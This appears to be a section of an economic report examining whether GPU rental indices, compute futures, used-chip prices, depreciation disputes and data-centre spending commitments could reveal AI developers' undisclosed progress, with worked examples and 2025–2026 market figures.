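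Ornn, a start-up founded in 2025, bases its index on completed rentals instead. Polymarket (2026), a prediction market that settles bets with Ornn's H100 index, describes the index as the first for compute built only from recorded transactions. Ornn's competitor Silicon Data publishes daily benchmarks of on-demand rental rates, according to CME Group (2026), the Chicago exchange company. Semafor, a news outlet, reported in May 2026 that neither start-up could see the contracts of the largest companies. Both relied on spot prices from smaller clouds such as Crusoe and Nscale, and these prices tend to be more volatile.

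Each month, SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 cloud companies, buyers and sellers about the contracts they are signing, and reports the range of prices between the 25th and 75th percentiles. It checks the answers against transactions, including some that it arranged itself. Of the three methods, only this one covers privately negotiated contracts. However, SemiAnalysis also sells price data and helps AI companies find chips, so it has reasons to want an active market. A monthly survey is also slow for detecting private progress. If a developer's private models are about two months ahead of its public ones, the survey will produce only two readings before that progress becomes public.

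On the day in October when the index of completed rentals was $2.74, the median advertised price was $3.53, or 29% higher. EconoTimes, which doesn't name the source of either figure, warns against comparing them directly because the two measures use different data and cover different periods. The index covers only neoclouds and gives more weight to larger rentals. The median is based on 36 prices from 34 providers, all weighted equally.

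That difference in weighting could produce the whole gap even if every customer paid the advertised price. Suppose three providers charge $2.50, $3.50 and $4.50, and customers rent 800, 150 and 50 GPUs from them. The median advertised price is $3.50. The average that customers pay is

(800 × 2.50 + 150 × 3.50 + 50 × 4.50) / 1,000 = $2.75.

Most people rent from the cheapest of the three providers, so the median gives the other two prices far too much weight. If the cheapest provider sold out, the average would rise even though no provider had changed its price.

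SemiAnalysis also publishes an hourly composite index that mixes methods. According to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the index takes one price an hour from each provider, gives hyperscalers more weight than neoclouds, and adds the survey results for the H100. It rejects implausibly large jumps in a provider's price, reuses the last price for a while when one is missing, and blends in new survey results gradually. These rules keep errors out, but they would also tend to smooth away the sudden rise an observer would look for if a developer had rushed to rent chips.

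### The rise of early 2026

The two H100 series from SemiAnalysis describe the same months very differently. The midpoints below are halfway between the ends of the survey range.

| Month | Composite index | One-year contracts, range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 | $1.70 |
| December 2025 | $2.81 | $1.45–2.00 | $1.73 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 | $1.78 |
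| February 2026 | $2.83 | $1.80–2.35 | $2.08 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.35 |
| April 2026 | not given | $2.10–2.70 | $2.40 |

One-year contract prices rose by 38% between October and March, while the composite fell by 1%. SemiAnalysis doesn't explain the difference, but a likely reason is that the composite gives heavy weight to hyperscalers, whose published prices may change slowly. Someone who followed only the composite would have missed what SemiAnalysis calls a great shortage. On-demand H100s had sold out by February, so new customers couldn't rent them at the on-demand price.

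Ornn's index moved much more. Its price for a B200, the newer chip, rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 about six weeks later. In May, Semafor reported that Ornn's H100 price had risen 63% in a month. By October, the completed-rentals figure of $2.74 was up 4.6% over 30 days and down 1.8% over the latest week. These numbers can't safely be combined into one series because they come from different indices and measure different kinds of rental, so it is unclear how much of the spring's rise lasted.

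The rise had several publicly known causes. SemiAnalysis emphasises AI agents most. These are models that carry out long tasks on their own and use far more compute than a chatbot answering a question. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was quickly gaining users, and the company's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $25 billion about a quarter later. People were also generating huge numbers of images and videos with Google's Nano Banana and ByteDance's Seedance, and AI start-ups were spending the money they had raised on chips.

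Supply was getting worse at the same time. Memory prices soared in January, and contract prices for two common types were heading for four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than the extra cost of the memory, and some cloud companies delayed or cancelled new data centres because the returns no longer looked good enough. Customers already renting H100s kept them, and some renewed at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, even though a newer and better chip was available.

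The shortage itself also pushed prices up. Renters kept on-demand GPUs they weren't sure they needed, because they might not get them back. Cloud companies ordered hardware early to avoid the next price increase, and those orders helped cause the increase. SemiAnalysis doesn't estimate how much each cause contributed, which would be difficult because nearly all of them got stronger between January and March.

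Private progress might have contributed to the rise in rents. Rents on one-year contracts began to climb in January, and in February Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the model SemiAnalysis mentions first in describing the surge in demand. Anthropic's staff knew how good the model was before its release. But the memory shock also came in January, older versions of Claude Code were already popular, and Anthropic had little reason to rent H100s on one-year terms. Because there were so many ordinary explanations, the 38% rise should barely have changed an observer's estimate of what developers were hiding.

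### What public prices leave out

SemiAnalysis divides the rental market into three segments by contract length, each with different customers. The segment with the most public information is the least important to frontier developers.

| Segment | Typical length | Main customers | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | Under 3 months | Anyone who needs flexible capacity | Advertised prices and some transactions |
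| Mid-term | 3 months to about 3 years | Start-ups, smaller AI developers, some overflow from large buyers | Surveys |
| Long-term | 4 to 5 years | Frontier developers | Occasional announcements and leaks |

Short-term rentals are mostly capacity left over after cloud companies sign longer contracts. The mid-term market is bigger, and SemiAnalysis regards the one-year price as the most sensitive measure of a shortage because it reflects demand from both smaller customers and large buyers who have run out of capacity elsewhere.

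A single long-term deal often covers 50 or 100 megawatts of computing equipment, and 50 megawatts is enough for about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The developer gets a guaranteed supply and a say in how the data centre is built, while the neocloud gets five years of predictable income that it can borrow against, and neither gains much by publishing the price.

An outsider who learns that Microsoft has rented a large cluster from a neocloud may not know whether Microsoft or another company will use it, because hyperscalers sometimes rent capacity and resell it to AI developers. They do this because banks lend more cheaply to neoclouds when a hyperscaler promises to pay.

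When the terms of large compute contracts become public, the price can be far from the spot price. Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, or roughly $11 per GPU-hour, which was about twice the spot price of the same chips at the time. A developer needs thousands of chips in one place and strong security for its models, and it will pay extra for both. The usual assumption that large customers get a discount can therefore be badly wrong in a shortage.

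Some chips never have a rental price. Google designs its own AI chips and runs many of them in its own data centres. If it moved 50,000 of them from answering search queries to running a secret model, no rental index would record the change.

Developers can still affect public prices indirectly. Most of the new large clusters are already reserved for them. SemiAnalysis reports that they have also been renewing their contracts for old H100s and H200s and renting some chips on shorter contracts. Each renewal keeps chips from returning to the smaller market.

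A made-up example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose long-term customers hold 90 of every 100 chips and everyone else rents the other 10. If the long-term customers keep one more chip, or 1% of the total, everyone else has 10% fewer. If these smaller renters cut their use by about 5% whenever rents go up 10%, the public rental price must rise by about 23% before demand matches the remaining supply.

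Public rental prices might be quite sensitive to a developer discovering that it needs more compute, but a data centre delay that kept 1% of chips off the market would raise prices just as much.

### Do rents jump when developers release models?

Some investors think that every major model release coincides with a jump in B200 rental prices or comes just before one. Their evidence is a chart of Ornn's daily B200 index from September 2025 to April 2026 with the releases marked on it, including OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February and GPT-5.5 on 23 April. A plausible explanation is that newer models often need a lot of memory, and the B200 has more than older chips.

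Eight months is too short a period to establish a link between price jumps and model releases. AI companies release models so often that a jump on any date is likely to be near a release. Suppose there were ten major releases, spread evenly. About 20 of the 35 weeks would then fall within a week of a release, so a jump on a random date would have a 57% chance of matching one. Three random jumps would all match 19% of the time. If a release can also count by coming at any time before a jump, almost every jump will match one.

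The comparison doesn't show what rents did in weeks without releases, and it lets the observer decide what counts as a major release or a jump after looking at the chart. Supply was also changing. In November 2025 the B200's price fell almost to that of the H200, an older chip, as new supply arrived, and in early 2026 memory became scarce. A fair test would decide in advance which releases to include and how large a rise counts as a jump, then compare release weeks with all other weeks. It could also check whether B200 rents rose by more than H100 rents, to rule out some causes that affect every chip.

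Even if the connection survived that test, only a rise before the release could reflect private knowledge, because a rise afterward would show that people wanted to use the new model. Ornn's B200 index more than doubled in the weeks before GPT-5.5 went on sale, which fits that timing. But OpenAI gets most of its chips from long-term contracts, and customers of other companies were competing for B200s throughout those weeks.

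Even a clear rise before each release might mean only that developers rent extra chips to prepare for a launch, which they would do for a mediocre model as well as a brilliant one. The chart also can't include models that developers keep internal, because those models have no release date to mark. They are the kind of private progress that outsiders most need help detecting.

### The futures market that didn't open

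In 2026 several exchanges tried to create a better price for GPU rentals. CME planned to start trading two futures contracts on 5 October, one for the H100 and one for the B200. Each would represent one month's rent for one GPU and pay out in cash based on a Silicon Data index (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*). A data-centre owner could sell futures to guard against falling rents, and an AI company could buy them to guard against rising rents. Traders would have been able to take positions up to three years ahead.

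CME's compute futures have not begun trading, so there is no trading volume or curve of forward prices to examine. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, extended its review by 45 days to 9 November because the contracts raised new and complex questions, according to Sachwert Magazin's *Die Milliardenfrage hinter dem KI-Rohstoff Rechenleistung*. More than 100 organisations and individuals responded to the agency's request for comments, according to *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026). On 4 November CME agreed to wait at least another 60 days. The earliest possible start is now early 2027, according to *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界 that relays reports from the *Financial Times* and The Information.

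CME asked, as a condition of its agreement, that no other regulated exchange be allowed to list similar contracts during the extra review. Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), which owns the New York Stock Exchange, is planning GPU futures based on Ornn's indices but hasn't started trading them either.

The CFTC worries that a few large suppliers could influence rental prices, and that an index of private deals is hard to supervise. Andrawes Bahou, who runs the start-up Compute Desk, told the agency that indices based on short-term rentals would probably be manipulated, because it costs little to move prices in such a small market. Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia, warned that connected companies could rent to each other to give a false impression of demand.

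A hypothetical example shows how this could be profitable. Suppose an index averages the prices of 5,000 rented GPUs, and a trader rents 500 of them for a month at $1 an hour above the going rate. She raises the average by 10 cents an hour, at an extra cost of about $365,000. If she also holds futures on 10,000 GPUs for that month, the 10-cent rise earns her about $730,000. Limiting the influence of unusual prices helps protect an index from this, but also makes it slower to reflect real changes, as with SemiAnalysis' composite.

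There is also a possible conflict of interest. DRW, a trading firm, has invested in Silicon Data, and 金融界 reports that DRW has decided to trade products based on Silicon Data's indices. This isn't evidence of wrongdoing, but it does explain why a regulator might want to know exactly how the index works before allowing people to bet large sums on it.

People can already make smaller bets on chip rental prices in prediction markets. In May, Kalshi traders gave a 40% chance that B200s would rent for at least $5.91 an hour that Friday, Semafor reported. *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, questioned why CME's contracts needed a long review when Kalshi was already offering something similar.

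These markets appear to be small. In June, Polymarket announced its first large institutional trade on GPU rents, worth between $100,000 and $1 million. That would pay for about 37,000 to 365,000 H100-hours at October prices, and even the upper figure is only enough to run 500 GPUs for a month. On Kalshi, sports dominated trading, and financial and economic contracts of all kinds made up less than 1% of volume in the 30 days to 20 November, according to UA.News' *Kalshi institutional trading volume rises 4,124%*. The price of a contract on next Friday's rent is also weak evidence about the effects of a model that may not come out for months.

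### What a forward price would add

A forward price is agreed now for GPU time at a later date. Because GPU time can't be stored, today's rent doesn't reflect news about next year's demand, but a forward price could.

If contracts for June 2027 cost $2.80 an hour and an informed trader expected H100s to rent for $4 by then, she would expect to make $1.20 an hour on each contract, or $876 over a month of about 730 hours. As she and others bought, the price for June 2027 would move towards $4, while the spot price might not change.

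It would probably stop short of $4 even if everyone agreed with her forecast. Cloud companies that want guaranteed income may accept a lower price to get it, and buyers want some compensation for risk. So

forward price = expected spot price + risk premium,

where the premium can be negative and can change over time. A rise in the forward price could mean that traders expect higher rents, or just that fewer cloud companies want insurance this month.

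The forward curve is the set of forward prices for successive dates, and its shape would help explain a rise in spot rents. If a late delivery of chips had caused the rise, prices for next month would go up but those for 2029 would hardly move, because traders would expect rents to fall once the chips arrived. If traders instead expected models to do much more valuable work soon, prices for later dates should go up as well. Even a flat curve for the H100 would be a sign of optimism, since a chip normally earns less as better ones replace it.

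Private contracts already contain some of this information. If a one-year H100 contract costs $2.40 an hour and a two-year contract costs $2.20, the implied rent for the second year is $2.00 an hour, ignoring interest, because the two years must average $2.20. SemiAnalysis collects prices for terms of up to five years but sells most of them only to subscribers. An exchange would publish them every day.

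Daily prices would also let researchers look for informed trading. After a developer announced a breakthrough, they could check whether long-dated contracts had risen in the preceding weeks while the spot price stayed flat. They can't do that now because there is no public record of what traders expected rents to be in 2028 or 2029.

Even with a forward curve, observers couldn't tell private progress from public optimism, because a widely believed forecast would raise long-dated prices just as an insider's buying would. Those prices would also rise if traders expected new data centres not to get enough electricity.

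The companies with the best information may not trade compute futures. Frontier developers have already locked in prices for much of their compute for years ahead, so they have less need to hedge. Don Wilson, the founder of DRW, said in a podcast interview quoted by Semafor that hyperscalers benefit from opaque prices, which gives them a reason to stay out too. CoreWeave's founders know this kind of trading well from running energy hedge funds, yet in May the company had no busy compute-trading desk. If these companies don't take part, prices will depend mainly on traders who have to guess what the developers know.

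## Resale prices and the life of AI chips

Someone who buys a used GPU pays for the rent it will earn until it breaks or costs more to run than it brings in. GPU time can't be stored, but a trader who expects high rents in 2029 can buy a chip now, so used prices can respond to news about later years.

### From a price to a forecast

Suppose a chip earns rent R in its first year, which the tenant pays at the end of the year, and the rent then falls by a fraction g every year. The buyer's discount rate, r, is the annual return she needs to make the purchase worthwhile. To her, the chip is worth

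price = R / (1 + r) + R(1 − g) / (1 + r)² + R(1 − g)² / (1 + r)³ + …

Each term is (1 − g) / (1 + r) times the one before, so the sum simplifies to

price = R / (r + g).

This assumes that r and g never change, and that the chip always has a tenant, costs nothing to run and never wears out.

In September 2026 SMM, a Chinese company that reports market prices, recorded an offer to sell an H100 server for 3.4 million yuan. The highest rent for such a server in the Yangtze River Delta, the region around Shanghai, was 85,000 yuan a month, or 1.02 million a year. Dividing the rent by the price gives r + g:

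1.02 / 3.4 = 30%.

If the buyer needs a 12% return, the price implies that she expects rents to fall by about 18% a year, which would halve them in three and a half years. If she needs 18%, the expected fall is only 12% a year. CoreWeave's bonds yielded roughly 18% in late November, according to *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026).

Running costs also lower the figure. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), a paper on the economics of inference, puts maintenance at 3% of the purchase price per year and multiplies the electricity bill by 1.3 to 1.5 to cover cooling and other overheads. Suppose the server draws 10 kilowatts, electricity costs 0.6 yuan per kilowatt-hour and the multiplier is 1.4. Electricity then costs about 74,000 yuan a year and maintenance 102,000, which leaves the owner 844,000 yuan, or 25% of the price. The implied fall in rent is now 13% a year, but this assumes that running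 costs fall as fast as rents, which is unlikely, and ignores the server's limited life.

| Assumptions, with a 12% discount rate | Implied yearly fall in rent |
|---|---|
| No running costs, server lasts for ever | 18% |
| Running costs fall as fast as rent, server lasts for ever | 13% |
| Constant running costs, server lasts 8 more years | 6% |
| Constant running costs, server lasts 6 more years | 1% |

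The same two quotes therefore fit both rents that fall quickly and rents that barely fall. Six to eight more years is a reasonable estimate of the hardware's remaining life. The operators of Jean Zay, a French supercomputer, keep their GPUs busy 85–94% of the time for five or six years and then move them to lighter work for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026).

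The quotes are also weak evidence, because SMM warns that a single offer can't represent the market, and the quoted rent is the highest in the region. With the average rent of 81,600 yuan in SMM's *H100 Approaches 90,000, H200 Buyout Price Rises for Three Consecutive Days*, r + g is 29%. The same bulletin lists H200 servers at 5.45 million yuan to buy and 130,000 to 140,000 yuan a month to rent, which gives a similar 29–31%. But both pairs of prices come from a market distorted by US export controls, which make servers scarce. The controls may also lead Chinese buyers to expect less competition from newer chips, in which case the implied rate partly reflects their expectations about US policy.

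### Why old chips gain or lose value

The rate g combines several influences that can't be separated using the price alone. If better chips lower an old chip's rent by 30% a year while growing demand raises it by 17%, the rent falls by 18% a year, since 0.70 × 1.17 = 0.82. The rent also falls by 18% a year if better chips lower it by 20% and demand raises it by 2.5%.

Ornn's *On GPU Depreciation* attributes most of a GPU's loss of value to newer chips rather than wear. More useful AI models raise a GPU's value. According to Ko's *AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다"…네비우스, AI 투자 거품론 반박*, Chase Lochmiller, who runs the cloud company Crusoe, says that A100s now rent for more than in 2020 or 2021 and H100s for more than in 2023, and he credits better models. His claim about the H100 is hard to reconcile with spot prices. According to Latent Space's *$2 H100s*, early H100 rents started at about $4.70 an hour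 and passed $8, while the index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 in October 2026. He may have meant long-term contracts.

Old chips can also hold their value because of a shortage, without any advance in AI. An A100 server draws at most 6.5 kilowatts, so it suits older data centres designed for about 20 kilowatts per rack. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* says that Nvidia's current racks need 120 to 140 kilowatts and liquid cooling. Owners of old buildings can't install these racks without rebuilding the power supply and cooling, so they keep earning money from their A100s. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* adds that models anyone can download give older GPUs useful work, but demand from these public models reveals little about what frontier developers are hiding.

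An observer can learn more by comparing used prices with rents. Ignoring running costs, the value of the 3.4-million-yuan server rises by about 11% if buyers expect a shortage to raise rents by 40% for one year only, and by 40% if they expect the increase to last. If today's rent stays the same but buyers now expect rents to fall by 10% a year instead of 18%, the server's value rises by 36%, to 4.64 million yuan. Used prices that rise faster than rents are therefore a sign that buyers have become more optimistic about rents in later years.

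As with forward prices, that optimism could come from an insider or from a popular forecast. Some secret advances would instead lower the price of used chips, such as a new model that needs more memory than old chips have, or a way to do the same work with far fewer chips.

### The dispute over depreciation

Companies publish their own estimates of how long chips last. Under straight-line depreciation, a company spreads the cost of a chip evenly over the chip's expected useful life. A $30,000 chip reduces profit by $5,000 a year if the company expects it to last six years, and by $10,000 a year if it expects three. A longer estimate raises current reported profit without changing how much cash the company has spent.

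Amazon depreciated its servers over three years until January 2020, when it moved to four, according to theCUBE Research. It later moved to five and then six, but returned to five for some equipment in January 2025, according to IntuitionLabs. That same month, Meta raised its estimate of the useful life of most of its servers to 5.5 years, which added $2.59 billion to its 2025 net income, according to Feeley's *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (2026). Among neoclouds, CoreWeave uses six years and Nebius four, Bizety's *GPU Depreciation* reports. Companies that buy similar chips can reach different estimates, so a change in one company's figure is poor evidence of secret knowledge.

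Critics argued in 2025 that these lives were much too long. Jim Chanos, an investor who bets on falling share prices, wrote in July that if Meta's AI chips lasted only two or three years, most of its profits were materially overstated. DSHR's Blog (2025) quoted a calculation that three-year depreciation schedules could take $780 billion off the combined market value of five companies. In November Michael Burry, known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, accused the big AI spenders of understating depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He estimated a GPU's economic life at two to three years, according to Hashrate Index.

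CoreWeave and Nvidia disputed short estimates of chip life, and their examples count against a universal life of two or three years. CoreWeave's chief executive said it had rented out a batch of H100s again at 95% of the original price, and in August 2026 he disclosed an A100 contract that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip came out. Nvidia's finance chief said that A100s sold six years earlier were still fully in use. But CoreWeave also said that contracts up for renewal covered a very limited share of its chips, and a fully used chip may be earning much less than it once did.

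Technology analyst Azeem Azhar estimated that AI compute outside China brought in $25 billion of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, slightly more than its $21 billion of depreciation, according to Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines*. If chips lasted half as long as the accounts assume, depreciation would roughly double and the surplus would become a large loss.

### Rents above the straight line

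In October 2026 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) compared Ornn's GPU rental data with a six-year straight-line depreciation schedule. Asianet Newsable reports that a16z found rents for every GPU it tracked were 9% to 143% above that schedule. iXBT's *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) attributes the same numbers to a16z but describes them as increases since 1 January: 9% for the A100, 54% for the H100 and 143% for the H200.

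The 9% and 143% figures can't be both rent increases since January and distances above the six-year line, if the line starts from January's rents. The line would have fallen by about 13% by late October, so a rent that had risen by 9% would be 26% above it, and one that had risen by 143% would be 181% above it. Starting the line when each chip was launched doesn't solve the problem, because the A100's line would have reached zero in 2026. Asianet Newsable also reports that H200 rents rose 160% in the year, which would put them more than 160% above a line that has fallen since January, rather than 143%. It is safer to use the finding only as evidence that rents rose during 2026.

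The choice of dates also matters. iXBT reports that H100 and B200 rents fell about 23% from their January level in the first quarter, while straight-line depreciation over six years would have been only 4%. The same comparison in March would therefore have supported Burry. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that by late November, Ornn's H200 index had dropped 16% from its peak earlier that month.

Comparing rents with a straight-line schedule also has a conceptual problem. The schedule describes what a chip is worth, and rent needn't fall in step with value. Imagine a machine that earns $100 a year for exactly six years and then breaks. After three years its rent is twice what a straight line would predict, but it has only three years left, just as its owner assumed. Rents above the line therefore don't prove that a chip will last longer than the accounts assume. Testing that requires knowing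 what buyers pay for old chips.

### What buyers and lenders pay for old chips

Evidence on used prices is thin, and the available figures disagree. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a paper about building AI systems from discarded hardware, collected second-hand prices for two Nvidia chips. By March 2026, the 40-gigabyte A100 had fallen to $1,900, 84% below its launch price, and a V100 from 2018 cost $60, a loss of more than 99%. These are average falls of about 27% and 48% a year. The paper's fitted curves also show chips losing value at an increasing rate as they age, which conflicts with the constant g in the simple formula.

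Blockworks, by contrast, reports that the H100 has kept nearly 80% of its original value and that the A100 has kept most of its value. Part of the gap may come from differences in the products being priced, since an 80-gigabyte A100 or a complete server is worth more than a single 40-gigabyte card. Even the lower A100 price doesn't refute a six-year depreciation schedule. In March 2026, when the chip was nearly six years old, it sold for 16% of its original value, while straight-line depreciation would have left about 3%.

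Barkr, a firm that values AI hardware, publishes a monthly index of used GPU prices. The index compares each GPU model's price with its own earlier prices, so a change in the mix of chips on sale doesn't affect it. It rose from 100 in July 2024 to 118.2 in March 2026, so the typical model had become 18% more expensive despite being 20 months older. Barkr combines public listings with private transactions that outsiders can't check. Sellers may also be slow to change their listed prices when the market turns.

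Lenders have a stronger reason to value chips carefully, because they may have to sell them if a borrower defaults. Nvidia says its best GPUs can earn money for up to ten years, but some banks and credit investors count on only three or four, according to Mint's *Nvidia wants AI chips to become fungible asset*. These lenders may still expect the chips to have some use after that. A neocloud is most likely to default when GPU rents have collapsed, and its lender would then be selling GPUs at the same time as other neoclouds' lenders. A cautious bank will plan for the low resale price that would result, even if it thinks a high one is more likely.

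The size of a loan doesn't reveal what the chips are worth either. CoreWeave's $8.5 billion loan of March 2026 relies on a contract under which Meta pays for computing capacity, and Exame's *Como chips de IA viraram lastro para empréstimos e dívidas bilionárias* (2026) reports that CoreWeave is due to repay it in full by 2032 without refinancing. The lenders are therefore mostly judging whether Meta will pay. Loans that depended on the chips alone would be more informative, but bankers in Asia told Chuang and Liu, in *Banks chase risky chip loans*, that such lending was still at an early stage there, partly because of doubts about how to estimate the long-term value of GPUs. Lenders also respond to politics. The Straits Times' *Billions in data centre deals grind to halt after AI chip curbs* reports that banks paused billions of dollars of data-centre loans linked to Chinese companies when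 the US tightened its export rules in November 2026.

### When a developer gives up old chips

If a developer knew that its next models would make compute far more valuable, it would want to keep even its old chips. A sale might therefore suggest that it has no such knowledge. A buyer should also be wary, as in the no-trade theorem, because the developer may know something that makes the chips worth less.

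In May 2026 SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, leased its whole Colossus 1 data centre, with more than 220,000 GPUs, to Anthropic, a direct competitor. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble connecting the site to its other data centres and had problems with mismatched chips. *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, from Tom's Hardware, adds that SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public, which made rental income attractive. These reasons could explain the lease even if SpaceX had not lost confidence in its own models or learned to train them with fewer chips.

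In November Anthropic reportedly decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. Sen attributes this to SemiAnalysis in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, and none of the companies immediately responded to requests for comment. SpaceX was offering the chips to new tenants at about $5 an hour, when Ornn's index of actual rentals stood at $6.53. Elon Musk said that Anthropic would probably rent more from SpaceX in future. He also said that rents were falling only for groups of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs, according to ITHome's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”*. The discount on a cluster ten times that size doesn't fit his claim well, but he was referring to clusters built for training, and the H200s may not qualify.

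Anthropic may have found newer chips cheaper to use, expected less demand, or learned to get more work out of each GPU. Leaving was also easy under the terms Musk described in May. CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic* reports him saying that the Colossus lease ran for 180 days, after which either side could end it with 90 days' notice. METR had found only weeks before the decision that Anthropic's progress had sped up, which is evidence against reading the decision as a sign that its research had stalled.

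A developer's sale of chips would be more informative if the developer had no replacements on order and still had customers waiting for capacity. It would then probably have found a way to do more with fewer chips, or expected demand to fall. These explanations would have opposite implications for its private progress, and the sale alone wouldn't show which was true.

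## Data-centre spending and estimates of hidden compute

Most of the industry is ordering new chips rather than giving up old ones, and these orders involve far more money than the market for used hardware. A developer that had made good progress in private would probably order more chips.

### Money already spent

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $207 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to *Financial Times* figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Most of it went on chips and the buildings that house them. The nine-month figures below come from *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), and the full-year plans come from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

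| Company | July–September 2026 | January–September 2026 | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.8bn | $175.7bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet | over $50bn | $132bn | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | $106bn | $170bn |
| Meta | $35bn | $83.1bn | $135–145bn |
| Total | $207bn | $496.7bn | $720–740bn |

Fitzgerald's nine-month total is higher, at over $515 billion. Leases probably explain part of the gap, since companies differ in whether they count leased equipment as capital spending.

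With Oracle included, the companies spent $556.9 billion in those nine months, while their operations generated $542.9 billion in cash, according to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). They now need savings, loans or share sales to keep building at this rate, so their spending also depends on investor confidence. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that 52% of fund managers in Bank of America's November survey expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut within six months.

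### Money promised

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so most of their plans appear as contracts to rent compute later. Anthropic's filing of 10 November, made as it prepared to sell shares to the public, lists $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) adds that Anthropic expects about half of the total, $451.6 billion, to fall due before the end of 2030.

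Anthropic has spent far less than this so far. Its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The $70.7 billion due next year is about four times as much per month.

The promises also differ in how firm they are. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as they deliver it. Its agreement with SpaceX could be worth up to $120.5 billion, but from early 2027 either company can give notice to end it.

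Estimates of Anthropic's total computing commitments have changed quickly for reasons unrelated to its plans. Reuters reported at least $518 billion in late September, and MarketWatch estimated up to $807 billion a month later. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) explains that the estimates use different sources and count different kinds of contract. The total in the November filing is 74% higher than the Reuters figure, but this does not mean that Anthropic raised its commitments by that much in six weeks.

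OpenAI makes no public filings of its own, so outsiders add up its commitments from suppliers' statements and press reports. *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026) puts the total by 4 December at over $730 billion: about $300 billion to Oracle, $250 billion to Microsoft, $138 billion to Amazon and just over $20 billion each to CoreWeave and the chip maker Cerebras. Many of these amounts are upper limits. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein estimate that the disclosed deals would cost OpenAI $614 billion by 2030 if every project went to plan, according to IT之家's *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*.

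OpenAI's actual compute spending is much smaller. It committed to about $50 billion for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. Companies can also scale back large promises before they pay. Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest $100 billion in OpenAI but bought a $30 billion stake instead, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

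### What an order reveals

To see how private good news should affect a developer's order, suppose a GPU costs $20,000 a year to reserve and brings in $50,000 if the developer needs it and nothing otherwise. The developer should keep adding GPUs until the chance of needing the last one falls to 20/50, or 40%. If it expects to need 100,000 GPUs, with a standard deviation of 30,000, it will order about 108,000.

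Now suppose the developer's tests show that a new model will earn twice as much per GPU. The last GPU is then worth buying even if there is only a 20% chance of needing it, so the developer orders about 125,000, only 16% more than before. If the tests also show that it will need 50% more GPUs on average, it orders about 175,000. Orders therefore respond more to news about how much compute a developer can use than to news about how much each chip will earn.

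Anthropic's orders have grown as this reasoning would predict if the company had made private progress. According to Tom's Hardware, its minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later. The orders coincided with the acceleration that METR measured, which Anthropic's staff would have noticed first. But customer demand is enough to explain the orders without any private progress. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, and customers wanted more compute than it had.

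A binding minimum on spending is still better evidence of a company's confidence than an upper limit. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic has to keep paying for compute. A company that doubted its next models would be reluctant to accept those terms.

### Why the evidence is weak

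Anthropic links its recent results to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. Chips that arrive in December 2026 therefore reflect what its managers believed in the second half of 2025, long before they saw the models they are testing now. New orders reflect what managers believe now, but mostly about 2028.

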